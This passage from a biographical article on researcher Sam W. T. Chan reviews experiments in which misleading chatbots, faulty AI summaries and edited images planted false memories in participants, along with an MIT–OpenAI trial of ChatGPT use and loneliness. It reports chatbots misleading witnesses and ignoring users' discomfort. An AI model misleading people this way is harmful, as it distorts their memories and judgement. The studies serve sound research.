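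The misleading chatbot also reduced people's confidence in their correct memories compared with the honest conditions. The robbery study had found no such effect. The difference might be related to the material, since a chat about an article can cast doubt on much of its content, while the police chatbot's misleading questions concerned five details. Hedrih notes that the participants had no personal stake in the articles, answered immediately and had only one source of information. In everyday life, they could have gone back and checked the information.

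### Faulty summaries from Georgetown and Washington

In 2026, a separate team at Georgetown University and the University of Washington tested how AI summaries affect eyewitness memory. Their design derives from a well-known experiment in which Loftus and her colleagues led people to remember a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 331 people watched an animation of a red car that came to a stop sign or a yield sign, turned and hit a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary that was either accurate or wrong about details of the scene.

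Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the details correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a faulty one. These figures come from two different groups, although headlines presented them as a fall from 84% to 45%. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from faulty summaries misleading people and how much from accurate ones reminding them, because there is no result for people who read no summary.

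The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. The result helps answer the question that the robbery study left open. At least with written summaries, people seem to absorb a false detail just as readily when told that a person wrote it, so the danger depends less on any special influence of AI than on how often it makes mistakes and how many people read them.

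The team also tested how often that might happen by having ChatGPT and Gemini summarise animated traffic videos. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central events, and 95% did not mention that the car had hit a pedestrian. Such omissions are a serious problem for police departments that want AI to summarise body-camera footage. They differ somewhat from the errors in the memory experiment, where the summaries gave a wrong detail. An officer might well notice if a summary left out a collision.

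Differences between the studies may explain why a faulty summary had such a large effect here and no clear effect in *Slip Through the Chat*. The Georgetown and Washington groups were much larger, and their participants had a day or two to forget the sign before reading about it. A small traffic sign may also be easier to misremember than a main point in an article read minutes earlier.

### Safeguards and possible treatments

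After the robbery study, Chan and colleagues proposed explicit warnings about misinformation and interfaces that encourage critical thinking. The photo study and the Georgetown and Washington result both suggest that a simple warning is not enough. Pataranutaporn and colleagues therefore suggested labels prompting people to stop and consider whether an image is accurate. They cited research in which similar prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation online, but did not test the labels' effect on memory.

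Their other proposals include detecting AI-altered media in systems that handle court evidence, training judges, lawyers and police to recognise it, and requiring political campaigns to disclose their use of AI. For witness interviews, the robbery study suggests keeping false premises out of the questions and not telling witnesses that their answers are right. This would apply to human interviewers too.

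The same papers discuss whether changing memories could sometimes help people. A therapist might show someone with post-traumatic stress disorder a series of edited images, each slightly less distressing than the last, to weaken the emotions attached to an event. Another idea is to edit a photo of a past speech to improve the speaker's posture, so that the speaker remembers the speech as more successful. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say the therapeutic use would need strict ethical rules and supervision by mental health professionals, and should not aim to erase or completely falsify memories. None of the three experiments involved patients or measured distress, so these remain suggestions. A false memory of a good speech also seems unlikely to help much at the next one if the problems with the first were real.

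### Press coverage

The Atlantic covered the robbery study in 2024, and newspapers carried an opinion column about all three experiments in September 2025. The column, which also appears as MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, calls Pataranutaporn the lead author of all three, although he shared that role with Chan and Suri on the first. He told the columnist that manipulating memory differs from deceiving people with a convincing fake website because people "don't usually question their own memory".

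The photo study drew more attention in October 2026, after Pattie Maes discussed it with *The Washington Post*. Other writers then repeated her account, including Yildirim (2026) in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the study recent, though the researchers had first released it in 2024. A Chinese version of the *Post* article, IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), kept the qualification that research has not shown that ordinary use of AI necessarily causes cognitive decline or permanent damage to memory.

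Chan does not appear to have commented publicly on these experiments on her own. The conclusions and proposals above come from papers she co-wrote, and her co-authors gave the interviews.

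## The chatbot well-being trial and the professorship in Singapore, 2025 to 2026

The tests of Chan's memory devices were too short to show whether people might rely too much on an AI assistant. In March 2025, she was one of eleven co-authors on a four-week trial of how regular conversations with a chatbot affect people's loneliness, social lives and dependence on the chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang was the first author and Chan the fifth. Seven of the authors, including Maes and Pataranutaporn, were at the MIT Media Lab, and the other four worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

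Some earlier studies had found that even brief chatbot use could reduce loneliness. Others had found that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, could come to feel responsible for its apparent needs and emotions, which sometimes harmed their mental health.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. All used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Their average age was about 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

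The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type to the ordinary ChatGPT, speak to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or speak to a version with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They created the voice versions by giving the model special instructions, which changed what it said as well as how it sounded. A difference between the voice and text groups could therefore come from the wording rather than the voice.

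Within each mode, the researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a non-personal topic each day, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

Four questionnaires measured the outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning of a higher score | Scale | Average when first measured |
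|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling more lonely and isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | More contact with people, including family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | More distress at separation from the chatbot and a stronger felt need for it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | More excessive or compulsive use that harms the user's life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

The first two scores are separate because someone can feel lonely among friends or content alone. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, so they missed any change during that week. Both averages were close to the bottom of the scale, so most participants showed few signs of either problem.

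### Voice, topic and time

The next table shows differences in scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's first score, age, gender and daily usage. A dash marks a difference that the researchers did not report as significant.

| Difference in final score | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
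| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | 0.03 (p = 0.09) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | 0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily usage | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At equal usage, people in both voice groups ended the trial slightly less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than those who typed. The neutral voice group's advantage in loneliness was 0.04 points, which few people would notice in their own lives. That is about a twentieth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, which was 0.77 points for loneliness scores at the start of the trial.

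The figures for daily usage are harder to interpret because the unit is unclear. The paper's graphs show usage in minutes. If the figures are also per minute, ten extra minutes a day would correspond to one extra point on the dependence scale and 0.3 on the loneliness scale. If the researchers instead standardised usage, so that one unit was a typical difference between participants, the relationships would be weak. Either way, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial.

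The phrase "at equal usage" also matters for the comparison between voice and text. The engaging-voice group talked to the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group for 5.6 and the text group for 4.4. If the usage figures are per minute, the engaging-voice group's extra 1.8 minutes over the text group would correspond to a dependence score about 0.18 higher, which would more than cancel the engaging voice's advantage of 0.11. A company deciding whether to give its chatbot an expressive voice would need to know the overall effect, including any extra time people spend with it.

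Adjusting for usage also makes the comparison less reliable. The researchers assigned the modes at random, but the mode then influenced how long people talked. Using the chatbot for ten minutes a day was unusual in the text group but less so in the engaging-voice group. The people who used it that long in each group may therefore have differed in ways that also affect loneliness, even though the groups as a whole were similar at the start.

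Fang and colleagues then tested whether the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. They report that greater use generally went with worse outcomes in all three modes. This relationship was significantly worse for the neutral voice than for text on socialising and problematic use. They also conclude that the benefits for loneliness and dependence diminished with heavy use, but they describe no significant difference between modes in how those two outcomes related to use.

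Participants assigned personal conversation topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, these differences were no longer significant. Dependence rose more steeply with use when the topics were non-personal, which suggests that people can become dependent without emotional conversation. The researchers speculate that some people may come to rely on a chatbot to make decisions and solve problems, and lose confidence in their own judgement. This resembles the concern about memory aids, but the dependence questionnaire measured distress and need, not whether people could still think or remember without help.

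The paper is inconsistent about how non-personal topics affected socialising. In the results, heavier use was associated with a smaller loss of social contact in the non-personal group than in the open-ended group, but the discussion associates long non-personal conversations with lower socialising. The positive coefficient of 0.05 supports the account in the results.

### Heavy use and its causes

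The researchers set a minimum of five minutes a day but otherwise let participants decide how long to talk, so the findings about heavy use are correlations. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week of the trial might feel lonelier, see fewer friends and spend more time with the chatbot, even if the chatbot had no effect on any of this. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up happened later.

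The abstract describes the relationship as a correlation, but the word "impacts" in one results heading implies that usage affects loneliness and socialising, which the design cannot show. A stronger test would randomly assign people to use the chatbot for either five minutes or half an hour a day.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT but cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

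Few participants were heavy users by everyday standards. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum the researchers had asked for, and the text group averaged less than that. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. This makes the trial a poor guide to the effects on people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. The researchers also note that four weeks may be too short to reveal long-term effects, and that restricting people to one mode or type of topic is unlike normal use.

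OpenAI's involvement is another reason for caution, since the company had an interest in how its product appeared. However, the paper includes results unwelcome to OpenAI, such as worse outcomes among heavier users and those who used ordinary text ChatGPT. The findings apply to OpenAI's models and their safeguards, and another company's companion chatbot might behave differently.

### What participants told the chatbot

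The researchers used AI classifiers to label what participants and the chatbot said. Text conversations had more emotional content than voice conversations, even those with an engaging voice, and participants disclosed more about themselves by typing than by speaking. This may be partly because typing is more private in a public place. The researchers also suggest that text lets people imagine whatever voice or personality they find comfortable.

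The chatbot was more supportive in text than in voice. Classifiers labelled 47.4% of its text messages as empathetic, compared with 42.7% for the engaging voice and 28.5% for the neutral voice. They also labelled 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring a user's discomfort or need for space, compared with 3.2% of text messages. The researchers think this could be partly because the chatbot sometimes cuts people off in voice conversations before they finish their thoughts.

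Such differences might help explain why text users were more dependent, but the model's instructions varied along with whether people used text or voice. The trial did not separately test whether empathetic replies cause dependence.

One of the paper's proposals is that a chatbot should become more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, and should encourage that person to see other people. Encouraging human contact seems sensible, but the case for more distance is weaker, because the neutral voice was already the most distant of the three and heavier use of it was associated with the worst results. The researchers warn that too little emotional support could be harmful, and a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be hurt if it becomes distant. A trial of the proposal would need to check for such harm.

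Participants who had used companion chatbots before tended to end the trial more dependent, as did those who trusted ChatGPT more. Participants answered the trust questionnaire at the end, so greater trust could be a result of dependence as easily as a cause.

The finding about the gender of the voice may deserve more attention. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender scored 0.17 higher on loneliness and 0.16 higher on dependence, larger differences than any between voice and text. Because the researchers randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, this is closer to an experimental result than the findings about trust or past use. But it came from a search through many traits, so another study would need to confirm it.

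dblp's *Sam W. T. Chan*, a list of her publications last updated on 3 February 2026, includes the trial only as a preprint, with no journal version. It also lists a companion preprint by the same eleven people, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, with the OpenAI authors first. The trial used that project's methods for estimating how long people spent with the chatbot and for classifying emotional content.

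### The move to NTU

Chan's trial paper lists her under MIT, although she was due to have started at NTU by then. According to her MIT Media Lab profile, she was to become an assistant professor in NTU's College of Computing and Data Science in January 2025 and was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs for her own group. NTU lists her among its new faculty for 2025, in the Graphics, Interaction, Visualization & Reality research group.

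She also kept a position at MIT for a time as a research affiliate. The Media Lab now lists her as a "Former Research Affiliate" but gives no end date. Some other pages are out of date, including dblp, which still listed MIT as her current affiliation in February 2026.

At NTU, Chan's stated interests are closer to her doctoral work than to the experiments on false memories and chatbots. They include wearable devices that read signals from the body, brain-computer interfaces, and virtual and augmented reality for accessibility. A brain-computer interface measures brain activity and uses it to control or adapt a device. NTU's staff directory also lists ageing and healthy brain ageing, and her Media Lab profile mentions sleep and attention.

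### Papers and awards from 2025

Most of the papers Chan published in her first year at NTU came from her collaborations at MIT. One of them, ReLive, dealt with autobiographical memory in virtual reality, as *Total VREcall* had earlier. Valdemar Danry, Eli Villa, Chan and Maes used videos of people's pasts to build virtual spaces that the people could walk through. They remembered the events more vividly and with stronger emotion after walking through these spaces than after watching the footage.

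This could be valuable to someone who wants to revisit a childhood home or a family celebration. But a vivid memory is not necessarily accurate. A virtual reconstruction, like the AI videos in the photo experiment, might add convincing details that were never there, so it would be useful to test accuracy along with vividness.

Another paper dealt with people who want to change how they see themselves. In *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*, Fang, Chua and colleagues (2024) note that traditional exercises ask people to picture the person they would like to become, which may not work well for those who struggle to visualise. Two ProspecFit participants had this difficulty. Fang's team explored speech instead, using an AI-generated version of the person's own voice to express emotion. Chan was the third of six authors. The second, Phoebe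 Chua, was from Chan's old lab, the Augmented Human Lab, which had since moved to the National University of Singapore.

NTU credits Chan with two best paper awards in 2025, one from CHI and one from the virtual reality conference IEEE VR, but does not name the papers. The IEEE VR entry probably refers to ReLive. If so, NTU overstates the award, because the project received an honourable mention, according to the headline of MIT Media Lab's *"Re·Live" project receives Honorable Mention for Best Paper at IEEE VR 2025*.

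The CHI entry is less certain because Chan had two papers at the 2025 conference, the self-voice project and the experiment on edited photos and false memories, and NTU's entry could refer to either. It could also be another honourable mention. CHI gave 50 best paper awards and 201 honourable mentions from 5,014 submissions, according to *Best Paper and Honorable Mention Awards at CHI 2025* (Vogel and Ciolfi, 2025). A best paper award would put Chan's paper in the top 1% of submissions, and an honourable mention in the top 5%.
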